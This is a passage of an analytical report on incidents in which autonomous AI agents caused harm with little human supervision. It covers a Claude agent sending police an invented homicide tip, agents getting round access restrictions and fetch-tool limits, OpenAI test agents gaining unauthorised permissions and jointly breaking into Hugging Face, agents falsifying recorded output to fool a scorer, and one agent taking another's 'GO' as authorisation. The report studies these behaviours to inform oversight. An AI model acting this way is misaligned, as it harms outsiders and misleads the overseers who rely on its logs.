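In its tip to Philadelphia police, the agent wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting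 forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports. That was 81 days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

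The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or avoided the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. In most of these cases, as at OpenAI, an agent that could not finish its task worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

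The false tip is also at Level 5, since nobody was involved between the assignment and the submission. The agent's only relevant permission was to fill in and send web forms. An approver would have seen within seconds that the tip was invented and could easily have stopped it. But a job that covers random web pages is hard to supervise page by page.

### What high autonomy added

The table gives the earliest time at which the agent's operator is known to have learned of the harm.

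| Incident | Feng and colleagues | COAST | Known harm | When the operator knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum advice | 1 or 2 | Not security work | Internal data visible to the wrong staff | Within about two hours |
| Replit's deletion | 3 or 4 | Not security work | A live database deleted, then restored | Soon afterwards |
| Espionage campaign | 4 | CL3 or CL4 | Break-ins at some of about 30 targets | Throughout |
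| Hugging Face | 5 | CL5, then off the scale | Credentials, internal data and code taken | After nine days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins | 5 | CL5, then off the scale | Access to an outside system | After about seven months |
| False police tip | 5 | Not security work | One message marked as spam | Within 81 days |

The accidents at Level 5 took the longest to discover, as one would expect when nobody is present and a log is the only record. Logs also pile up faster than people can read them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It did not find the earliest, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software and found no other cases as serious.

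A Level 5 user has little to rely on besides the log, which can also be wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had falsified some of the recorded output in roughly 7% of them. The falsifications it found were small trials, which the agents meant to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

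Incidents that don't involve AI agents can also be discovered late. Optus took about 14 hours to notice its outage, and Boden's sabotage lasted about three months. The cases in the table that were discovered late were also all tests that harmed outsiders and left the operator's own systems working. Lemkin noticed quickly because he needed his database. If an unsupervised agent deleted a busy shop's records, the owner would probably find out within the hour.

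The number of agents and the way they worked together seem more specific to autonomy. Wijk and colleagues, at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped their current work and built on it. A single agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

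OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, agents fail together because they share a model. The simulation leaves out this second route, in which one agent's bad idea spreads to the others through messages.

It is less clear how much the cooperation achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But the agents also got in each other's way, and by July 13 they had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. The finer details are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.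 OpenAI also set the scope of their inquiry, which adds to the uncertainty.

The agents recreated the approval step without a person. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent, so an arrangement like this could count as Level 4. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join.

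No person planned the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents carried it out mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. NotPetya also hit victims its creators probably didn't have in mind, but as a fixed program it could not adopt a new aim. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had reason to watch for an attack on Hugging Face coming from a test at OpenAI.

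The agents also gained permissions that nobody had given them. Officially, they could run code in a sandbox and install software, so the damage they could do looked limited. A risk score based on granted access can therefore be far too low for an agent that is good at breaking into computers.

Speed also mattered, though people can be fast too. Muneeb Akhter deleted a database every 35 seconds by hand, but he did so for less than an hour. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, which over three days would be about one every 15 seconds. The agents went from running code in one place to controlling machines across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. One person would need about 156 hours to approve every event at 33 seconds each, the typical time with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt.

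### Similar autonomy, very different harm

The agent that sent the false tip had about as little supervision as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. All of them were working on automated tests, and nobody approved their actions. Yet the police never read the tip, while the attack forced the company to rebuild part of its infrastructure.

Several differences could explain this. The Haiku agent worked alone, on a task it could finish in a few steps, with a tool for using web pages. OpenAI's agents had tools for attacking software, a more capable model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and in many cases a task they could not complete. They could also run for days. None of these differences changes an agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

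The false tip was also harmless partly by luck, because a spam filter that neither Anthropic nor the agent controlled intercepted it. If the website had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or a grieving family might have heard of a new lead. Judging the agent by this outcome alone would understate the harm it could do by submitting another false form.

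OpenAI's later experiments come closer to a fair comparison because they keep the task the same. When the company ran the hacking test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI doesn't describe adding a person to approve the actions, so the improvement seems to come from other safeguards. The company measured this with a test it designed after the incident, and the figure may not hold for new kinds of misbehaviour.

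These incidents can't show how often unsupervised agents cause harm. All the Level 5 cases come from tests or internal use, and the most serious come from tests with safeguards switched off. In unsupervised security tests, the frequency ranged from 9 of 43 runs at the UK institute to three incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched. The models, the tasks and how carefully people looked for incidents all differed.

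Both companies responded mainly by restricting agents' access and monitoring them more closely. OpenAI is isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models. Anthropic has cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Neither company has announced that a person will approve each action, so most of these agents will presumably stay at Level 5.
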